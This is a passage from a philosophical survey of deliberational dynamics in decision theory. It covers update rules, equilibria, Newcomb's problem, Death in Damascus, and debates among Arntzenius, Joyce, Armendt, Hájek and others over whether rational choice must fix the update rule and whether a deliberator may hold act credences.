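In discrete steps, the Darwin map makes her spiral away from the equilibrium instead of cycling around it. Joyce's convention adds 1 to every utility, so each revision multiplies the product of the credences by (1 + *U(R)*)(1 + *U(P)*)(1 + *U(S)*). These factors average 1, so unless they are all equal, their product is below 1 and she moves further out. Adding a larger constant makes her steps smaller, but she still spirals outwards. The discrete Nash map doesn't quite settle either, but a higher *k* keeps it closer to the equilibrium.

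If the Darwin deliberator reached the equilibrium, all three moves would be tied, and on Joyce's view she could pick any of them. But her credences never settle, so she never gets that verdict, and if she has to stop deliberating, the move that looks best depends on when she stops. Huttegger and Zollman raise a similar difficulty in biology, where calling a state an equilibrium implies that evolution can reach it, but the usual equilibrium analysis doesn't model how evolution proceeds.

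### Small changes with large effects

The Darwin deliberator circles endlessly only when a win adds exactly as much to her payoff as a loss subtracts. If a win added slightly more, the product of her credences would rise and they would spiral in to one third each. If it added slightly less, they would spiral out. Mathematicians call such a system structurally unstable, because arbitrarily small changes to its equations alter its qualitative behaviour.

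Lauro and Huttegger use this instability to argue that a decision situation can leave features of deliberation under-determined, and to answer an argument by Hare and Hedden. In Hare and Hedden's example, a perfect predictor fills three crates, *A*, *B* and *C*, according to which one he expects the agent to take. If he predicted *A*, crate *B* holds more than crate *A*, and otherwise the two hold the same. So *B* is never worse than *A* and may be better. A causal decision theorist who knows that she is rational becomes sure that she won't take *A*, and therefore sure that he didn't predict it. Under the remaining predictions, *C* is never worse than *B* and may be better, so she rules out *B* as well. She takes *C*, as he predicted, and finds it empty, while people who take *A* get a million dollars.

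Lauro and Huttegger reply that decision instability and structural instability undermine this argument. If the predictor foresaw *C*, all three crates are empty, so an agent who is certain of *C* regards it as no better than the others. Putting one cent in crate *A* whenever he predicts *C* would be enough to make *A* look better to her, and certainty of *C* would no longer be an equilibrium. This helps causal decision theory against Hare and Hedden, but it is a problem for anyone who wants deliberation to deliver a definite answer, because if the course of deliberation is under-determined in such cases, the theory's advice may be too.

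Skyrms's players take everyone in the game into account when they deliberate. Alexander's *Local interactions and the dynamics of rational deliberation* (2010) allows interactions to be local and finds that rules that led to the same outcome in Skyrms's book can then lead to different ones. Deliberation may also be drawn to equilibria that are not Nash equilibria of the underlying game. Skyrms had reported a result in favour of the Nash rule, in the form known as the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, but under local interaction Alexander finds that Bayesian deliberation seems more likely to avoid the non-standard outcomes. It is therefore hard to choose a rule by its performance, which depends on the setting.

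### The rule for credences about the world

So far the agent has revised her credences about the world by Jeffrey conditionalisation, which keeps her conditional credences fixed. This is a second update rule, and she could use a different one, as the players do in Skyrms's model of games. There, each player works through the other's calculations and adopts the result as a prediction. Harper shows that this method can conflict with fixed conditional credences. In one of his examples, a player's credence in her own act rises from 0.545 to 0.624 while her credence in her opponent's act rises from 0.692 to 0.782. For Jeffrey conditionalisation to produce both figures, one of the conditional credences would have to be 1.2, which is impossible.

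The choice between these rules matters a great deal to an evidential decision theorist, who directly weights outcomes by conditional credences. In Huttegger's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent thinks the predictor is right nine times in ten. Taking one box then has an evidential expected utility of 900,000, and taking both has 101,000. If she holds the conditional credences fixed, these figures never change, and she ends up taking one box.

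Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey thought that an agent in Newcomb's problem shouldn't hold her conditional credences about the prediction fixed. As she learns more about the beliefs and desires that the predictor relied on, her act should become weaker evidence about the prediction. Skyrms modelled this by letting the difference between her credences conditional on each act shrink to zero as she becomes certain of either act. Taking both boxes looks better to her only when the difference is below 0.001, the ratio of the thousand dollars to the million. Her choice therefore depends on her starting credences. If she starts undecided, she moves towards taking one box until the difference has shrunk to 0.001, and stops there, almost certain that she will take one. If she starts close enough to certain that she will take both, she goes on to take both.

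Huttegger replaces this with the independence dynamics, under which the conditional credences move towards each other throughout deliberation, whether or not her act credences are changing. She may still move towards one box at first. But her conditional credences keep moving even when the two acts look equally good, so taking both boxes starts to look better and she moves towards that instead. She ends up certain that she will take both, whatever positive credences she starts with. Huttegger argues that equal expected utilities are no reason to stop deliberating while her act still carries evidence about the prediction. He accepts that the correlation may survive if she believes that the predictor knows things about her choice that she can't discover by reflection.

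Khan lets the conditional credences converge in the same way in Death in Damascus with the costly journey. An evidential decision theorist has one credence that the book names Aleppo if she stays and another that it names Aleppo if she goes. She finds the two cities equally good when these credences add up to 0.9, and she prefers to stay when the sum is higher. If Death is right 99 times in 100 either way, the credences are 0.01 and 0.99, so their sum is 1 and she prefers to stay. Khan thinks the most plausible way for the credences to converge is for each to move toward the other by the same amount, which leaves their sum unchanged. The agent then becomes certain of staying, whatever act credences she starts with. If Death were right only 80 times in 100 about people who go, the sum would be 0.81 and she would become certain of going.

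Adjusting the credences differently can change her choice. If she left the first credence at 0.01 and lowered the second to match, she would end up going to Aleppo, even if Death is right 99 times in 100. Khan finds such one-sided adjustments hard to justify, since both figures reflect the same reliability. But Khan also shows that if the two credences can change unequally, the result can depend on how fast they change compared with the act credences.

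The choice of dynamics also matters for causal decision theorists in Death in Damascus, though not in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better whatever they believe about the prediction. In Death in Damascus, with fixed conditional credences and continuous revision, the causal agent settles at a credence of about 0.449 that she will go. If her conditional credences move by equal amounts instead, they meet at 0.5. Staying is then worth 5 and going 4, so she becomes certain of staying.

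Or suppose that each conditional credence moves towards her current unconditional credence that the book names Aleppo, so that the gap between the conditional credences shrinks by a constant percentage per unit of time. She starts with a credence of 0.2 in going, which gives her a credence of 0.206 that the book names Aleppo, and she prefers to go. As her credence in going rises, her credence that the book names Aleppo rises towards 0.45, at which the cities would tie. But as the gap shrinks, her credence in going has less effect on her credence that the book names Aleppo, which stops rising before it reaches 0.45. Going keeps a slight advantage, and she becomes certain of going. If she had started with a credence of 0.8 in going, she would have become certain of staying. If her credence in going had first settled at 0.449 and only then had the gap begun to shrink, the cities would have remained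 tied and that credence would not have changed.

Some of this variation reflects a difference in what she believes. She has reason to keep the conditional credences fixed if she thinks Death's book tracks something about her that reflection can't reveal, and to let the correlation fade if she thinks Death went only by beliefs and desires she can now inspect. But neither belief is a reason for the correlation to fade before rather than after she has settled her act credences, and in the last example the order determines whether she ends up certain which city she'll choose or undecided between the two.

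## Replies: does a theory of rational choice need to fix the rule?

According to the objection's first premise, what is rational depends on the equilibrium that deliberation reaches. Arntzenius agrees that it depends on an equilibrium, but denies that the agent has to reach that equilibrium by deliberating. Joyce keeps the deliberation, but points out that different equilibria can permit the same acts. Armendt drops the equilibrium requirement, and so has to defend letting a choice depend on whatever the agent currently believes about herself.

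### Starting at the best equilibrium

Arntzenius developed his theory around Johnny and the button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to Johnny if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is. Not pressing is worth 0. He starts with a credence of 0.01 that he is a psychopath, which would rise to 0.9 if he became sure that he would press and fall to 0 if he became sure that he wouldn't. At first, pressing has an expected utility of 8.9. Once he is sure he will press, it has one of −89. (Arntzenius prints −80.)

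Let *p* be his credence that he will press. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 0.9*p*, and pressing is worth 10 − 99*p*. The two acts tie when *p* is 10/99, or about 0.101, which makes his credence that he is a psychopath 1/11. Arntzenius prints 10/110 for pressing and 9/110 for being a psychopath. At those credences pressing would still be worth 1, so a rule that seeks the good would go on raising *p*. Arntzenius seems to have taken 1/11 as the credence for pressing, rather than for being a psychopath, and then multiplied it by 0.9, but the slip doesn't affect his argument.

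To show that there is always some resting point, Arntzenius applies Brouwer's theorem to any continuous update rule, not only the Nash map. The theorem requires a finite-dimensional space of credences that is convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points) and compact (closed and bounded). The space meets these conditions when there are finitely many acts and states. A predictor who paid only agents whose final credences were all strictly between 0 and 1 would break the continuity. He sets such predictors aside because he thinks the dynamical laws of our world are continuous, so no physical system could behave that way.

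After establishing that equilibria exist, he drops the dynamical model, which he calls a "crutch". In his view, an ideally rational person is always in an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has higher utility. She is therefore certain that she will choose the act worth 2 in the Nice Demon problem and the green box among the three boxes, whatever hunch or rule she might have started with. Gallow calls a theory like this stable, because one can work out its advice from the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act. Skyrms's and Joyce's theories also require the agent's initial act credences.

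Arntzenius concedes in a footnote that there must still be facts about what a rational person's update rules should be, or nothing would define her equilibria. But he doesn't need to fix the exact rule, because all rules that seek the good share the same equilibria. He can define an equilibrium as a state in which no act looks better than the status quo. He can't, however, accept the resting points of every rule as equilibria. In his version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds 10 or nothing, the other holds 1, and the predictor is right nine times in ten. Under the Darwin map, an agent who is certain of taking only the first box stays certain, and she expects 9. An agent who is certain of taking both expects 2. If both states counted as equilibria, his preference for the better one would commit him to one-boxing, which he rejects.

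Even when equilibrium is properly defined, there may be no single best one. If a benefactor leaves equal prizes in Damascus and Aleppo, being certain of staying in Damascus and being certain of going to Aleppo are equally good equilibria, and the theory allows either. This seems harmless for someone choosing alone. In a game, though, the best equilibrium for one player may not be the best for another, and players who each aim for their own favourite can end up at neither.

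A more serious difficulty is that the best equilibrium may owe its value to something the agent can't influence. Suppose an infallible demon has predicted her choice and set these payoffs (the numbers are invented):

| | Demon predicted *A* | Demon predicted *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Do *A* | 10 | 99 |
| Do *B* | 0 | 100 |

Certainty of *B* is worth 100 and certainty of *A* only 10, so Arntzenius's condition selects *B*. But nearly all of the difference arises because both acts are worth much more if the demon predicted *B*. Doing *B* rather than *A* gains her 1 if it predicted *B*, while doing *A* rather than *B* gains her 10 if it predicted *A*. If she thought the two predictions equally likely, she would expect 54.5 from *A* and 50 from *B*. Small steps towards whichever act looks better would take her to *B* only if she started with a credence in *A* below 1/11.

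To meet the condition, she must therefore believe that the demon predicted *B* on the grounds that it would be better if this were true. Arntzenius could reply that an agent who knows she meets the condition has evidence that she will do *B*, and so that the demon predicted it. That makes her beliefs coherent, but so would knowing that she always occupied the worst equilibrium. The natural reason to prefer the best equilibrium is that people who occupy it end up richer, but Arntzenius dismisses that kind of argument when one-boxers use it against causal decision theory.

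Gallow finds another problem, a conflict with a causal version of Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Suppose an agent's choice has no causal influence on whether *E* is true, and two acts are equally rational if *E* is false. Then their overall ranking should match their ranking if *E* is true. Gallow's proof uses a case like this. There is a one in ten chance, whatever she does, that *A* pays 1 and *B* pays nothing. Otherwise, an infallible predictor has arranged for the act she won't choose to pay 1 and the other to pay nothing. The acts are symmetrical if the predictor set the payoffs and *A* is better if he didn't, so *A* should be better overall. But at equilibrium her credence in *A* is 5/9 and both acts are worth 0.5. The extra reason to do *A* makes her more confident that she will, which raises the value of *B* until the two tie.

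Gallow proves that a stable theory violates the principle if the theory forbids acts certain to turn out worse than every alternative and lets risk-neutral agents treat expected amounts like known ones. Skyrms's and Joyce's theories also violate it, but orthodox causal decision theory, which uses the agent's current credences, does not.

### Can Johnny avoid regret?

Arntzenius wants agents to be in equilibrium so that they can't foresee regretting their decisions. Since Johnny would regret either deciding to press or deciding not to, Arntzenius lets him make a "mixed decision", which means ending deliberation with particular credences in his acts.

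Plommer (2015) replies in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that Johnny would regret that as well. The argument starts from an analogy in which you are about to adopt two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. A $100 bet at even odds that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. But if you must bet that Tim is a dog when Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat when Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose. Averaging the values of the two fair bets gives the wrong answer because which bet you end up with is correlated with which bet would win.

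Johnny's final act is correlated in the same way with whether he is a psychopath. If he goes ahead with a mixed decision that gives pressing a probability of 10/99, he should expect −89 if he presses and 0 if he doesn't, or about −9 overall. By the same credences, pressing for certain and refraining for certain are each worth 0, so he would prefer either to the mixed decision.

The point generalises to any two-act problem in which each act looks worse on the supposition that the agent will do it, provided her conditional credences stay fixed. Write *U*(*A* | *B*) for the expected utility of *A* on the supposition that she does *B*. If she adopts a mixture *M* that gives *A* a probability of *p*, then

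$$U(M \mid M) = p\,U(A \mid A) + (1-p)\,U(B \mid B)$$

$$U(A \mid M) = p\,U(A \mid A) + (1-p)\,U(A \mid B)$$

Since *A* looks better than *B* on the supposition that she does *B*, the second quantity is larger whenever *p* is below 1. She would rather do *A* outright, so the mixture is not ratifiable. Plommer allows an exception when a predictor can foresee only the probabilities and not the resulting act. In that case, averaging is correct and some mixture is ratifiable.

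How much of a problem this is for Arntzenius depends on what a mixed decision is. Schwarz distinguishes two views of indecision. On one, it is a special psychological state, and an unconscious, chancy process then selects the act. On the other, which Schwarz thinks Arntzenius favours, it is only the agent's uncertainty about what she will do. Johnny's uncertainty isn't an option he chose over pressing, so he can't regret choosing it. But he still has to press or refrain, and whichever he does will be evidence that the other would have been better.

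Plommer's objection does not change where the equilibria are, because that depends only on which credences make the acts the agent might do tie for best. Plommer tentatively concludes that Arntzenius recommends the right credences for the wrong reason, and takes a better reason from Joyce.

### Joyce's free evidence

Joyce's reason is a principle he calls Full Information. Before acting on her expected utilities, an agent must take in all the freely available evidence that bears on what her acts would cause. Her own leanings are such evidence when they correlate with the state of the world. Johnny's initial credence of 0.01 that he is a psychopath implies a credence of 1/90 that he will press, yet the expected utility of pressing is higher by 8.9. As Plommer spells out the argument, if Johnny expects to do what looks best, he can't consistently be almost certain that he won't press. He has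 to revise his credences, and the conflict disappears only when the acts he might do have equal expected utility.

Joyce says that the details of the update rule "matter little". In Murder Lesion, they indeed don't affect which acts are permitted. Certainty of an act can be an equilibrium only if the act is ratifiable, and neither shooting nor refraining is. Every equilibrium therefore gives both acts some credence, which means that they are tied, and Joyce permits either. The same holds in any problem with two acts, neither of them ratifiable, whatever the rule and whatever credences produce the tie, provided that deliberation reaches an equilibrium. *Dicing with death* points out that something other than deliberation must then break the tie.

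The agent's preferences, by contrast, can change which acts are permitted. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) examines The Frustrater, a problem by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. An agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that share $100. If a reliable predictor predicted that she would take a certain box, he put all $100 in the other one. If he predicted that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The expected values of the boxes always add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more. A risk-neutral deliberator therefore rules out the envelope, though Spencer and Wells think it is the rational choice.

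Solomon gives the agent Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utilities instead. These start from an act's worst outcome and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well (in Solomon's example, the square of that chance). If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, the three options tie when the agent is about 0.85 confident that she will take the envelope. On Joyce's view, she may take any of them. If her equilibrium credences should also guide her act, she should usually take the envelope. Solomon leaves both interpretations open.

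Risk aversion can also remove the instability. Solomon changes the psychopath problem so that pressing is worth 100 or −1,000, and the credence in being a psychopath is 0.9 given pressing and 0.05 given refraining. A risk-neutral agent settles at a credence of about 0.05 in pressing, so both acts are permissible. A risk-averse agent who squares the chance of the better outcome becomes certain that he won't press. If rationality permits both attitudes to risk, as Buchak holds, then the verdict depends on something rationality leaves open, and this seems unobjectionable. So the objector can't reject all such dependence, and has to explain what is wrong with dependence on a hunch or an update rule.

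Joyce's reply is weaker when there are several equilibria. Suppose the man in Damascus can flee to one of four cities, two in the north and two in the south, and survives only if Death predicted the other city in the same region. No city is ratifiable. But he can settle into indifference between the two northern cities or between the two southern ones, and where he settles can depend on a slight initial leaning towards one region. So when there are more than two options, the lack of a ratifiable act is not enough to determine which acts are permitted.

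In the Nice Demon problem, Full Information makes matters worse. An agent who initially leans slightly towards *A* becomes certain of *A* as she takes in the evidence of her own deliberation. That evidence is freely available, but its content depends on her initial leaning. With the three boxes, two agents who begin with the same credences and take in all the evidence their deliberations generate can end up with different boxes because their rules differ.

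In the rock-paper-scissors problem, one deliberator's credences never settle. She always has new evidence to take in, so Full Information never lets her choose as long as she loses nothing by thinking further. Joyce could tell her to calculate the equilibrium and adopt its credences directly, in which case she may play any move. But he argued that she should choose from equilibrium because she should follow the evidence, and following the evidence doesn't lead her there. He would need a separate argument for adopting the equilibrium credences directly, and that would bring him closer to Arntzenius's position.

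### Armendt and current credences

Armendt avoids these difficulties by not requiring equilibrium. He holds that at every moment of deliberation, not only when she has to act early, an agent should do whatever has the highest expected utility by her current credences. She may stop deliberating because she is tired, is interrupted, or has reached equilibrium. Further deliberation may be a good idea, but causal decision theory doesn't demand it, and a rule that cycles forever poses no special problem.

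As practical advice, Armendt adds that the equilibrium in a lopsided problem can be very hard to calculate, but someone who recognises that deliberation would end in a tie can "just pick". This shortcut fits awkwardly with the rest of his view. At the start of Murder Lesion, the agent's current credences favour shooting, but the shortcut allows her to refrain. Armendt defends it by appeal to where deliberation would end, so it relies on the equilibrium that his theory was supposed to do without. He also notes that in problems with many options, the agent may need another way to exclude acts that would not survive deliberation. For example, a risk-neutral agent who just picked in The Frustrater might take the envelope.

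Armendt can treat dependence on starting credences as ordinary dependence on belief. An agent who is 90 per cent sure that she will do *A* in the Nice Demon problem is also 90 per cent sure that the demon predicted *A*, so she expects *A* to be better. If she has faced the demon fifty times and nearly always done *A*, relying on that credence is like taking an umbrella because rain is forecast. If her 90 per cent is a guess, the advice is only as reliable as the guess. But the same is true of someone who guesses at the weather, and the usual response is to criticise the belief rather than decision theory.

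Gallow's Three Doors problem shows how bad such a guess can be. Door *P* pays $100 for certain, and door *X* costs $100 for certain. Door *Q* pays $101 if an infallible predictor foresaw that the agent would choose *X*, and nothing otherwise. If her credence that she will choose *X* is above 100/101, *Q* has the highest expected utility, and on Armendt's view she should choose it if she acts now. She would then find nothing behind it. Her choice would depend on her expectation that she will choose the worst door, which she has no good reason to hold. Deliberation helps here, because under the Darwin and Nash maps every revision lowers her credence that she will choose *X*, so *P* soon has the highest expected utility and continues to have it. In the Nice Demon problem, deliberation reinforces the guess instead.

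Joyce's principle of evidential autonomy implies that one can't fault a starting credence merely for lacking support, which makes it harder to leave the problem to epistemology.

### Whether a deliberator may have act credences

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny that a deliberator should have credences about what she will choose, so on their view such credences should not decide anything. Levi argues that a rational deliberator must be certain that she will choose an admissible option, one that her principles of choice allow. An option she is certain she won't choose is not, in his sense, available to her. So every available option is admissible, and her principles don't rule any of them out.

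In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects several steps in the argument. A rational person may doubt that she will choose rationally. Even if she is certain that she will, she may not yet know which options are rational, and she deliberates to find out. And being sure that she won't order the white wine doesn't make her unable to order it.

Spohn's argument concerns betting. Suppose an agent prefers white wine to red by the equivalent of $1, and someone offers her a bet that she will order red. If winning would gain her $2, she will accept and order red, whether the stake is $3 or $30. Her willingness to bet depends on the gain, not the odds, so it reveals no credence. Wlodek Rabinowicz examined the argument in 2002 and concluded that deliberation need not rule out self-prediction. Hájek, who draws on that work, denies that credences are betting rates. In his example, he is highly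 confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would probably lie awake if he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep.

Spohn also argues that act credences play no role in choosing, since an agent does what she likes best. Hájek replies that they do play a role in causal decision theory when acts are correlated with states. In the Damascus case, the man's credence that the book names Aleppo and his credence that he will go there determine each other, given how reliable he thinks Death is. If he has no credence about where he will go, he can't have one about which city the book names, and then neither city has a causal expected utility. Banning act credences would therefore stop his hunch from determining the outcome, but only because the theory would no longer give him any advice.

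Huw Price suggests as a compromise that a deliberator may have act credences that are "muted", so that they don't guide her decision. Hájek replies that muted credences are still credences, so the proposal gives up the claim that a deliberator has no act credences. He also asks for a fuller account of what such credences are if they don't play their usual role. In Damascus, the man needs his credence about the book, and it determines his act credence, so the act credence would have to be muted while the credence about the book was not.

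Hájek thinks that an agent often has evidence for her act credences, such as her past choices or a slight inclination that only she can feel. Following Joyce, he adds that her own volition can override what onlookers know about her. Where she has no evidence, he suggests that equal credences may be reasonable, as at a fork in a maze. This would restrict the starting point in simple cases, but equal credences depend on how she counts her options. Someone choosing between red and white wine would give red a credence of one half, or two thirds if she counted red with port and red without port as separate options.
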